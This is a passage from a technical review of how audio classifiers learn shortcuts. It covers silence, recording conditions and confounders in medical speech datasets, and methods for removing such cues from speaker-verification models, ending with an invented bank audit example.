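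6. Keep the concepts on which at least three of the six models agree.

An auditor can use the method without access to the classifier's internals. The first two steps come from *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), in which Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues used about 3,000 masked copies of each clip. They tested the explanations on clips with known event times, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a piece inside the event gets a higher importance than a piece outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was close to 1 for a classifier that detected the word "little". They also added coughs to all the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech, and the explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92.

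### Five pairs of sounds

To test the full pipeline, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes chose five classes of sound and paired each with a second sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. They built two datasets for each pair. Every clip of the target class contains the second sound in the "paired" dataset, and none does in the "clean" dataset. The clips of the other four classes are the same in both datasets and never contain the second sound. Each class has 500 clips, including 50 for testing.

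They trained one classifier on each dataset. The table lists the concepts for the classifiers trained on paired clips and the number of audio-language models that agreed.

| Target and second sound | Concepts found |
|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Dog, clock | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
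| Car, male speech | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

Four of the classifiers had learned a shortcut by the researchers' criterion, and the dog classifier had not. The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts. For the bird classifier it found only "continuous sound", but an auditor could trace this to the wind by listening to the clips.

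Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but an auditor who did not know the planted sounds would still have had some seemingly false leads. The dog classifier's concepts include "sneezing", probably a small dog misheard as a sneeze, and the clean applause classifier's include "beep" and "explosion". Some of these leads may be real. Of the 30 applause clips explained, 21 also have crowd labels and 15 have music labels, and a fragment of music can sound like a beep. Nobody has tested whether that classifier relies on crowds or music.

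The agreement rule can also discard correct answers. Only one model, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, so the rule discarded its answer. The six votes are also not independent, since three of the models belong to the Flamingo family and two to the Qwen family. The requirement that a concept be absent from other classes can exclude real shortcuts too, because a classifier may use one background sound to recognise two classes.

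### Correcting the test for learned shortcuts

The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained on paired clips did significantly better on paired test clips than on clean ones. They scored the classifier by averaging its recall (the share of clips recognised correctly) for the target class with its recall for the other four classes together.

The two tests use the same clips for the other classes, so any difference in score must come from the target clips. But the target clips are different recordings in each test, and one set may be easier whether or not the classifier uses the second sound. For example, the classifier trained on clean clips had no wind in its training data, yet it scored 0.845 on the windy bird clips and 0.762 on the clean ones.

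Subtracting this change gives a fairer estimate:

corrected drop = (paired-trained: paired test − clean test) − (clean-trained: paired test − clean test)

For birds, this is (0.889 − 0.713) − (0.845 − 0.762) = 0.176 − 0.083 = 0.093. The last column below is a rough 95% margin, calculated from the published intervals as if the four scores were independent.

| Target and second sound | Original drop | Change in clean-trained classifier | Corrected drop | Margin |
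|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 | ±0.11 |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 | ±0.13 |
| Bird, wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 | ±0.13 |
| Car, male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 | ±0.13 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 | ±0.12 |

Laughter makes applause harder to recognise for a classifier that has not trained on the two together, so the original comparison understated the applause shortcut. For birds, the original drop was nearly twice the corrected one. After the correction, only the drops for applause and liquid are clearly above zero, and the drop for cars is borderline. If the bird classifier did not learn a wind shortcut, the pipeline was right not to flag one, which had looked like its only miss.

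The margins are approximate. Both classifiers scored the same clips, which probably makes the true margins narrower, but the calculated margins also leave out variation between training runs. Each test set has 50 target clips, so a larger test set would help more than a better formula.

The correction doesn't isolate the second sound completely either. Clips with both applause and laughter may come mostly from television studios, and a classifier trained on them could have learned the studio's acoustics. Mixing laughter into the same applause clips would show whether the classifier responds to the laughter or the acoustics. *SpurAudio* (2026) uses this kind of controlled mixing to test classifiers that learn a class from a few examples. It reports that leading methods, including those built on large pretrained models, collapse when the background changes.

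### From a lead to a finding

Importance values from a random forest have no sign, so they show that masking a piece changed the classifier's response but not whether it rose or fell. Before calling laughter a shortcut for applause, an auditor should therefore add laughter to clips of other classes and count how many the classifier then labels as applause.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this kind of count to confirm that their image classifiers relied on planted cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). They then tested whether explanations would reveal the cues to someone unaware of them. None of the methods they tried was reliable, and blur was especially hard to detect. In a study with 200 participants, no type of explanation helped people who had not been told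 what to look for. When an image did not contain the cue, explanations of a classifier that relied on it could look much like those of a normal classifier. An audio auditor therefore has to explain the classifier's outputs on clips in which the unknown cue is likely to occur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work even for unknown cues, and notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods. The audio pipeline has the advantage of summarising many clips in words. But its evaluation compared those summaries with known answers, so it does not show how well an auditor would do without the answers.

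### Matching people on recorded confounders

A confounder is a variable related to both the label and the sound, such as age in a dataset where the patients are older than the healthy controls. Matching makes the patients and controls alike in the recorded confounders. If a classifier's score falls sharply on the matched groups, the classifier probably relied on some of those variables, even if nobody knows how they affect the sound.

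The largest example in audio is *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), which used recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Participants read a sentence, exhaled sharply and coughed. Many were recruited through the national testing service, which mainly tested people with symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population.

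This recruitment made symptoms an unusually good predictor of infection:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

Labelling everyone with symptoms as infected would catch 96% of infected people and clear 73% of uninfected people, which gives an AUC of 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one.) The best audio classifier also had an AUC of 0.85 on a random split of participants.

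To build the matched test set, Coppock and colleagues grouped people with the same recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and answers on six health variables, such as cough and asthma. They then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from every group, 907 of each in total. The classifier's AUC was 0.62 on this set (95% interval 0.59 to 0.64) and also 0.62 on matched participants who joined after November 2021. This classifier had a different training set from the one that scored 0.85, but training on matched data raised the AUC only to 0.64.

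The remaining AUC above 0.5 could reflect an audible effect of the virus or a confounder that nobody recorded. The researchers replaced the sound features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should remove any sign found only in infected people, yet the AUC of one classifier fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They take this as a hint of unrecorded confounders but call their evidence inconclusive.

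Matching on symptoms also excludes real evidence of infection, such as a cough caused by the virus, because a questionnaire can collect it more easily. To estimate how audio would perform in practice, the researchers simulated a population in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. Audio alone had an AUC of 0.73, below the 0.76 for questionnaire data on symptoms and demographics, but combining the two raised the AUC slightly, to 0.79.

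Later work has not always controlled for symptoms as strictly. *SympCoughNet*, a 2025 classifier that combines audio with symptom information, had an AUC of 0.94 for men and 0.95 for women, but 0.85 among people with any cough and 0.79 among those with a new continuous cough. Other symptoms still vary within each subgroup, so they may partly account for even the lower scores.

#### Checking that the match worked

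Published claims that patients and controls are matched need checking. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) re-examined Swedish recordings of 68 people holding a vowel, 30 of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The original publication gives average ages of 72.0 for patients and 72.1 for controls, but counting each person once gives 72.7 and 65.1. The published figures probably count each recording separately, and one 80-year-old control supplied a quarter of all recordings.

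A classifier could therefore do fairly well using age alone. Scoring people by how close they are to age 78, without any sound, gives an AUC of 0.72. Kafentzis and Arvaniti repeatedly drew subsets of about 24 pairs, each consisting of a patient and a control no more than two years apart in age. On these subsets, age itself had an AUC of 0.51, so the matching had worked. A classifier based on sound still reached 0.72.

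The voice recordings thus probably contain some information about the disease or about another difference between the groups. The interval runs from 0.55 to 0.86. Participants used their own phones, and the released data don't describe the recording conditions, so the study could not match on them.

Matching can also introduce a new confounder. Webber, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparator Loss*, trained a model to score the severity of speech problems. To match the groups by age and sex, they had to include many healthy volunteers they had recorded under controlled conditions, while most patients had recorded themselves online. Webber and colleagues warn that the model may partly recognise healthy people by the recording conditions.

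### Alzheimer's disease without the speech

An auditor can look for shortcuts without listing forbidden cues by removing everything the classifier is supposed to use from the recordings. If the classifier can still predict the label, something else in the recordings predicts it, as silence does in synthetic-speech detection.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, looked for unlisted shortcuts in the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy controls describe the same picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) Accuracy on the original recordings was suspiciously high compared with accuracy on cleaned versions from two research competitions. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of input, including clips made by joining the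 silent stretches of each recording. They repeated the experiment on the Pitt recordings with the background noise reduced and the volume evened out, and on a Mandarin collection that used the same picture.

| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

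Accuracy on silence was nearly perfect in the original Pitt recordings. Cleaning removed most of that advantage but barely changed the Mandarin results, so it probably did little damage to the evidence in the speech. The researchers changed both noise and volume, so the results don't show which was the main cue.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained only on participants' speech uses the cue. When given the *interviewers'* speech instead, it predicted the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the same test in Mandarin. Shared background noise would explain this, although interviewers may also speak differently to people with dementia.

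*Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that not every classifier depends on the cue to the same extent. The team trained classifiers on original and cleaned Pitt recordings and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate set of 56 recordings. If the classifiers had learned mainly Pitt's noise, those trained on the original recordings should have done badly on Lu. Instead they did best, with an F1 score of about 0.74 averaged over the two classes. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right.) On Pitt itself, they scored close to the classifiers trained on cleaned recordings, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 15-point gap.

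One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues kept their pretrained speech model frozen, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs further, which gave it more chance to pick up the noise. The Lu corpus is also so small that the score could easily be off by 0.1. The two studies are compatible if the original recordings contain both a strong shortcut and useful evidence of disease that cleaning partly damages.

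Sun and colleagues describe both competition datasets as matched for age and gender, but their tables also show an age imbalance in one of them. The first, ADReSS, has equal numbers of patients and controls in every age band. In the second, ADReSSo, 28% of patients but only 8% of controls are between 75 and 80, so a classifier could still gain from recognising an older voice.

#### Silence in five other collections

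*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) extended the silence test to five more collections of clinical speech and concluded that classifiers often do as well with silence as with the full recording. The results vary more than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the range of F1 scores across three sets of sound features, before noise reduction.

| Collection and label | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
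|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| TORGO, speech disorder | 15 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 |

For depression, silence matches the full recording partly because neither predicts it well. Only 66 of the 275 participants are depressed, and labelling everyone "not depressed" gives a score of 0.66 because the average gives more weight to the larger class. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them covers about three people. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the researchers predicted the recording site instead, which one would expect silence to reveal. In MDVR-KCL, silence was much less informative than the full recording.

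Neurovoz is the most worrying case because silence was nearly as informative as the full recording, even though the dataset has more than a hundred speakers and its documentation describes the same equipment and surroundings for everyone. Noise reduction lowered the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62. The cue may be an undocumented difference in recording, but speech-detection software can also leave breaths and faint voice sounds in the "silence", and Parkinson's disease may affect those.

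### What each search misses

Suppose a clinic trains an Alzheimer's classifier on recordings in which a fan runs during the patients' sessions, the patients are older than the controls, and interviewers prompt the patients more often. Each search would find one of these cues:

| Cue | Explanations localised in time | Matching | Silence-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Miss it | Misses it unless someone noted the room | Finds it |
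| Age | Miss it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Prompts | Find them | Misses them unless someone counted them | Misses them |

Explanations miss the fan because it runs throughout the clip. Masking 40% of the pieces leaves the fan's sound in the other 60%, so no single piece stands out. The pipeline would probably have failed on the Pitt corpus for the same reason. Masking frequency bands instead of stretches of time could reveal a hum, but not an echo, which affects many frequencies at once.

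Matching also uses up data. Coppock and colleagues started with more than 67,000 people, and their matched test set had 1,814. With a few dozen patients, an auditor can match on one or two variables at most.

All three searches could miss a microphone that changes the tone of speech but adds no noise, if nobody recorded which microphone each person used. Testing on recordings from another clinic may reveal the problem. In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect tuberculosis from coughs. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on its own collection from Zambia and 0.58 on CODA, which covers several countries. Such a drop does not identify the cause, which may be domain shift.

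Zhang and colleagues narrowed down the cause by grouping predictions by country. They took a classifier trained on CODA and modelled on the best entry in a public competition, then averaged its predictions for people *without* tuberculosis in each country. For every 10 points that a country's tuberculosis rate was higher, the average predicted probability was about 12 points higher. Differences in the rate accounted for 95% of the variation between countries, although there was only one data point per country. The classifier was apparently recognising where a cough came from, and recording devices also differed by country. An auditor can make the same comparison for any group in the records, and a strong pattern points to a possible shortcut to check in the controlled tests.

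## Removing a shortcut and checking that it is gone

Suppose an audit shows that a speaker model gives two people higher scores when they are recorded in the same room. To fix this, the developers can change the training data, the training pairs, the loss, the finished embedding or the final score. Repairs made during training are the most thorough, but adapting them to new conditions usually means retraining or fine-tuning the network, as *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) points out.

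| Where the repair acts | When to choose it | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The team can record or edit speech | Recordings in which the cue no longer predicts the speaker | The edit damages the voice or leaves the cue in place |
| Pairs | Most speakers have several recordings | Speaker labels, or good guesses | Guessed pairs contain different people |
| Loss | The team can retrain the network | Usually labels for the cue | The cue survives in another form, or the voice suffers |
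| Embedding | The network has to stay fixed | Labels for the cue | Traces remain, especially in new conditions |
| Score | The team can change only the scoring | Trials like those in service | The correction suits one mix of conditions |

### Data and pairs

Developers can record each speaker in the other speakers' rooms. If suitable recordings already exist, they can draw positive pairs from different recordings of the same speaker, which greatly reduced errors in self-supervised training.

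Editing old recordings is cheaper than making new ones, but riskier. For example, trimming silence can remove real evidence of synthesis. Cleaning up noisy speech often fails to improve speaker embeddings, according to *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments* (2025).

An edit can also change what the label describes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured this harm on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark were both shortcuts. Swapping backgrounds during training raised accuracy on the worst combination of background and watermark from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird under the old label, accuracy fell to 63.4%, lower than with no repair. In audio, noise reduction that distorts voices could do similar damage, so someone should listen to a sample of the edited clips before training.

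### Training against the recording environment

Chung, Huh and Mun (2019), in *Delving into VoxCeleb*, used the fact that VoxCeleb's file names show which video each clip comes from. Each batch has three two-second clips per speaker, two from one video and one from another. Training alternates between two phases:

1. **Environment phase.** A small environment network receives the speaker network's features and learns to place clips from the same video closer together than clips from different videos. Only the environment network changes.
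2. **Speaker phase.** The speaker network learns to classify speakers, and also to make the environment network's two distances equal. The environment network stays fixed.

If d_same and d_diff are the squared distances between clips from the same video and from different videos, the losses are

environment loss = max(0, d_same − d_diff + m)

speaker loss = classification loss + α × KL( softmax(d_same, d_diff) ‖ (½, ½) )

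Here m is a margin and α sets the strength of the repair. The second term penalises unequal distances. For example, distances of 1 and 3 give a softmax of 0.12 and 0.88, which is penalised, while equal distances give ½ and ½ and no penalty. All three clips have the same speaker, so the environment network can't succeed by recognising the voice, but it can still use the speaker's mood or topic, which clips from one video also share.

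The table gives EERs for a 34-layer ResNet. For the replayed test, the researchers played the test clips through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with a conference microphone. The last column gives the EER for telling whether two clips of one person come from the same video.

| α | Ordinary test | Replayed test | Same-video detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.71% | 13.14% | 20.43% |
| 1 | 5.38% | 12.41% | 23.04% |
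| 10 | 5.26% | 10.56% | 25.74% |
| 30 | 5.37% | 10.58% | 26.38% |

Setting α to 10 lowered the EER by 2.6 points on replayed speech and 0.45 points on ordinary speech, which are relative reductions of 20% and 8%. Chung and colleagues report 24% and 9% because they divide by the new EER instead of the old one. Same-video detection was still far from the 50% expected from random guessing, so much of the session information remained. The networks were trained without added noise or echo, and adding them might have provided some of the same benefit.

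A common alternative is gradient reversal, which trains the encoder and a classifier together. The classifier learns to recognise the unwanted cue, and the encoder receives the classifier's gradient with its sign flipped, so it learns to make the classifier fail. However, the encoder may also discard useful information.

*Disentangled Representation Learning for Environment-agnostic Speaker Recognition* (Nam, Heo et al., 2024) adds a safeguard against this loss. An auto-encoder compresses each embedding into a code with a speaker half and an environment half, then rebuilds the embedding from the code. The method swaps the speaker halves of two recordings of the same person from different videos before rebuilding. The rebuilt embeddings match the originals only if the speaker halves are interchangeable and the codes have kept the rest of the information.

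They tested the method on VC-Mix, a set of trials that combines same-speaker pairs from different videos with different-speaker pairs from the same recording. The EERs are averages over three training runs.

| Network and repair | VoxCeleb1-O | VC-Mix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.95% | 3.05% |
| ResNet-34, gradient reversal | 1.13% | 2.95% |
| ResNet-34, auto-encoder | 0.86% | 2.58% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.89% | 2.92% |
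| ECAPA-TDNN, gradient reversal | 0.90% | 2.62% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, auto-encoder | 0.82% | 2.43% |

Gradient reversal alone made ResNet-34 worse on the ordinary list, and its results usually varied more between runs. The auto-encoder lowered the EER on both lists, but the EER was still about three times as high on VC-Mix as on the ordinary list.

### Separate embeddings for speaker and device

Kang, Mun and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled speaker and nuisance attribute embedding for robust speaker verification*, trained a network to produce two embeddings of each recording, one for the speaker and one for a nuisance, such as the recording device. A speaker classifier and a device classifier each receive both embeddings. Training has three aims:

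- The speaker embedding should reveal the speaker, and the device embedding the device.
- Each classifier should be as uncertain as possible when it receives the other embedding.
- Matching entries of the two embeddings should be uncorrelated.

Entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty. With six devices, entropy is log 6 = 1.79 if the classifier gives them equal probability, and 0.49 if it gives one device 90% and the others 2% each. The printed formula for the total loss omits the entropy term, which is meant to remove device information from the speaker embedding. The experiments used this term, so a reimplementation needs to include it.

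Maximising the classifier's uncertainty avoids a weakness of gradient reversal, which rewards any wrong answer. If a classifier always mistakes phone A for phone B and B for A, its accuracy is zero, but its answers still reveal which phone was used. For a similar reason, *SISER* (2026) uses entropy to remove speaker identity from an emotion recogniser. It also uses a larger classifier, because small ones can miss some of the dimensions that carry the unwanted information.

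Kang and colleagues tested their method on digits spoken into six handheld devices. It lowered the EER of an x-vector network from 2.26% to 1.07%, whereas gradient reversal raised it to 5.87%. When they trained on those six devices and tested on VoxCeleb1, the method lowered the EER from 22.6% to 19.9%. An ordinary x-vector network trained on VoxCeleb1 itself reached 11.6%, so removing the effects of a few known devices helped less than training on more varied recordings.

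Removal methods suit cues that have little to do with the voice. Olijslager, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, used gradient reversal to reduce gender, age and accent information in speaker embeddings. Making the reversal five times stronger lowered a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 85% to 67%, but raised the equal error rate for speaker verification from 31% to 40%. Gender is entangled with the voice, so removing it also removes speaker information.

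### Encouraging the network to use more features

The methods above require a label for the unwanted cue. Implicit feature modification, which Robinson and colleagues developed for contrastive training, doesn't need one, so developers can try it when they suspect a shortcut but can't identify it. During training, it shifts the embeddings to make the features the model currently uses less helpful.

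Let v be the anchor's embedding. Among all shifts of length ε, the one that raises the InfoNCE loss most moves the positive directly away from the anchor, to v⁺ − εv, and each negative towards it, to v⁻ + εv. Since v has length 1, this lowers the positive's cosine by ε and raises each negative's by ε:

perturbed loss = −log [ e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ e^((sᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ]

Training minimises the average of the perturbed loss and the ordinary one. The perturbed loss equals the ordinary loss with a margin of 2ε subtracted from the positive's cosine, so an ε of 0.1 corresponds to the margin of 0.2 often used in AM-Softmax.

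On images combining colours, shapes and textures, the method improved linear readout of all three features at every temperature tested, whereas changing the temperature alone had improved some features at the expense of others. Gains on practical tasks were modest. Accuracy on a dataset with 100 kinds of object rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best, and the r² for predicting one breathing measure from medical images in a lung disease study rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

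The method can't make a model favor the voice over the room when the training pairs fit both equally well. In the earlier calculation with four recordings, an ε of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.19 to 0.27 for both the room encoder and the voice encoder. The method is therefore best used together with training pairs that favor the voice.

### Repairing a finished embedding

If the network has to stay fixed, developers can remove the embedding directions that encode the cue. LEACE, a widely used method, fits a projection that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the cue from the data used to fit it.

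That guarantee does not extend to new data. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used separate data to find the directions, train the probe and test it, and found that some information remained. None of the five methods they compared found a compact set of directions in the speech model HuBERT that contained the speaker information of unseen speakers. Directions calculated from ten rooms may likewise miss part of the effect of an eleventh room.

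Nonlinear probes can also recover information that linear methods leave behind. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) address this with an auto-encoder whose decoder receives the unwanted property as a separate input, so the encoded representation does not need to contain it. They prove that the removal is complete if reconstruction is perfect and the representation is independent of the property. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything worth keeping, which is more plausible for the microphone used than for the speaker's accent. They tested the method on text, not audio.

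*A Stage-Wise Learning Strategy with Fixed Anchors for Robust Speaker Verification* (2025) freezes a trained network and trains a copy to produce the same embeddings from noisy speech that the frozen network produces from the clean version. This can make the copy less sensitive to added noise, but it also trains the copy to reproduce any effect of the recording microphone on the clean embeddings. Reducing the number of embedding dimensions is an alternative, but it also discards much of the speaker information.

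### Correcting the score

A bank that buys its speaker network from a supplier may be able to change only how it uses the embeddings. Heo, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Session Variability*, trained a small network to turn each speaker embedding into a session embedding. Its training pairs always have the same speaker. The loss pulls session embeddings together if the clips come from one video and pushes them apart if they come from two. The cosine between two session embeddings then helps to correct the speaker score:

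corrected score = speaker similarity − w × session similarity

Suppose a customer calling from a new place has a speaker similarity of 0.55 and a session similarity of 0.10, while an impostor in the customer's usual room has 0.60 and 0.90. With w = 0.1, the corrected scores are 0.54 and 0.51, so the customer now scores higher.

A more flexible version replaces the subtraction with a classifier that receives 100 speaker similarities and 100 session similarities, computed from shorter pieces of the two recordings. These are the EERs for ECAPA-TDNN:

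| Trials | Uncorrected | Subtraction | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | 0.77% | 0.75% | 0.71% |
| VC-Mix | 2.17% | 2.02% | 1.98% |
| VN-Mix (YouTube and telephone speech) | 6.90% | 5.84% | 4.22% |

The correction helped most on VN-Mix, which the researchers designed to expose this kind of bias. The classifier was also trained on the VOiCES collection, which may explain part of its advantage.

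The session network never trains on pairs of different speakers, so it might score similar voices as similar sessions. Subtracting its score would then discard useful evidence. The best w also depends on how often impostors share the customer's surroundings.

More recent systems correct scores for recording quality. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) feeds the score, the durations, the noise levels and the lengths of the embedding vectors into a logistic regression. This can compensate for a short or noisy clip but not for two clips sharing a room, because the added inputs describe each recording separately. *AMECxSV* (2026) adjusts scores from fixed embeddings using trial metadata, and discusses deferring uncertain decisions.

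### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

In adversarial training, the embeddings may still contain the shortcut after the classifier opposing the encoder has dropped to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as estimated from dialect and location. The opposing classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance is 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

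During training, the encoder keeps changing and can defeat the current classifier by moving information into a form it can't yet detect, without removing that information. A new classifier, or probe, trained on frozen embeddings doesn't have to keep up with these changes, which is why *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) uses one. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) adds that information can also survive because the opposing classifier is too small, or because the unwanted property is correlated with the one the network has to predict.

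The method of Kang and colleagues has a related gap. They train their device classifier only on the device embedding, so its uncertain predictions on the speaker embedding don't show that a classifier trained on the speaker embedding would fail to recognise the device.

An auditor should train several new probes, including nonlinear ones, and test them on speakers and rooms that the developers did not use. Whatever the probes find, only an intervention can show whether the system still uses the cue.

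### How one repair can expose another shortcut

Alavi analyses a linear classifier in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer:

margin = voice + cues that support the right answer − cues that support the wrong one

The answer is right if the margin is positive. By analogy, suppose a speaker model gives the voice a strength of 2, the room 1.5 and the phone 2.5 (invented numbers):

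| Trial | Margin before repair | Margin with the room removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Only the room misleads | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Only the phone misleads | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Removing the room cue improves the worst case, but the model now gets trials wrong when only the phone cue is misleading. It used to get these trials right because the room cue compensated for the phone cue.

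The same thing happened with the bird photographs. Removing only the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing only the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. With both removed, accuracy on the worst group was 98.2%.

A shortcut can also be harder to detect when a model has several. When Alavi gave an image classifier eight shortcuts, altering one rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcut in three of five training runs, while a test that measured changes in the classifier's score found all eight. An auditor should record how far an intervention moves a speaker model's similarity score, even if the decision stays the same.

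### The retest

1. Repeat the intervention that exposed the shortcut, using speakers and recordings that the developers did not use in the repair.
2. Run at least one intervention that played no part in the repair. It should change the same cue in another way, or change a different cue that might have taken over.
3. Measure errors on ordinary trials, both overall and for each important group of speakers and devices.
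4. Report the error rates before and after, the change in percentage points and the relative change, with intervals from resampling speakers.

Step 2 matters because a network can learn to resist one intervention, such as one type of simulated echo, without becoming less sensitive to real rooms. Step 4 includes both kinds of change because a relative change alone can be misleading, as it was in the comparison of spoofing detectors on padded clips.

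The auditor also has to decide how to set the threshold. Keeping the old one shows what would happen if the bank replaced the network and changed nothing else. But a repair often shifts all the scores, so a fair comparison also requires a new threshold for the repaired network, for example one that accepts the same share of ordinary impostors as the original did.

### A worked audit decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank finds that its speaker model too often accepts impostors who call from the same room as the customer. Before repairing the model, the bank and its auditor agree on limits. The model may reject at most 3% of customers, and may accept at most 1% of ordinary impostors and 2% of impostors who share a room or a phone model with the customer.

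The developers add simulated echo to the training data and use gradient reversal to discourage the model from encoding the simulated room. They report that the opposing classifier identifies the room no better than chance. Before testing, the auditor sets each model's threshold to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. To test real rooms and phones, the auditor records 150 new speakers on several phones at once.

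| Test | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers missed, ordinary trials | 3% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Impostors accepted, same simulated room | 2% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Impostors accepted, same real room, different phones | 2% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Impostors accepted, same phone model, different rooms | 2% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

The repair passes its own test, with a fall of 10.5 points, or 88%. It also works in real rooms and barely affects customers. But it fails the phone test: false acceptances rise by 4 points, or 80%, with a 95% interval of 2 to 6 points. The simulated echo never changed the phone, so the phone remained a useful cue in training.

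How much this matters depends on who attacks the bank. Suppose 20% of impostors have the customer's phone model, 2% call from the customer's room and 78% share neither. The overall false-acceptance rate is then

before: 0.20 × 5.0 + 0.02 × 8.0 + 0.78 × 1.0 = 1.9%

after: 0.20 × 9.0 + 0.02 × 1.8 + 0.78 × 1.0 = 2.6%

The repaired model would accept more impostors than the old one, so the auditor rejects it.

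The developers then record 400 people on eight phone models at once. They take positives from different phones and negatives from the same phone, and keep the simulated echo. The earlier phone test guided this second repair, so the auditor repeats the test with new speakers and phone models outside those eight. The model now accepts 1.2% of impostors who share a phone model and 1.3% of those who share a room, and both intervals stay below 2%. It rejects 2.6% of customers, slightly more than before but within the limit, and the auditor approves it.
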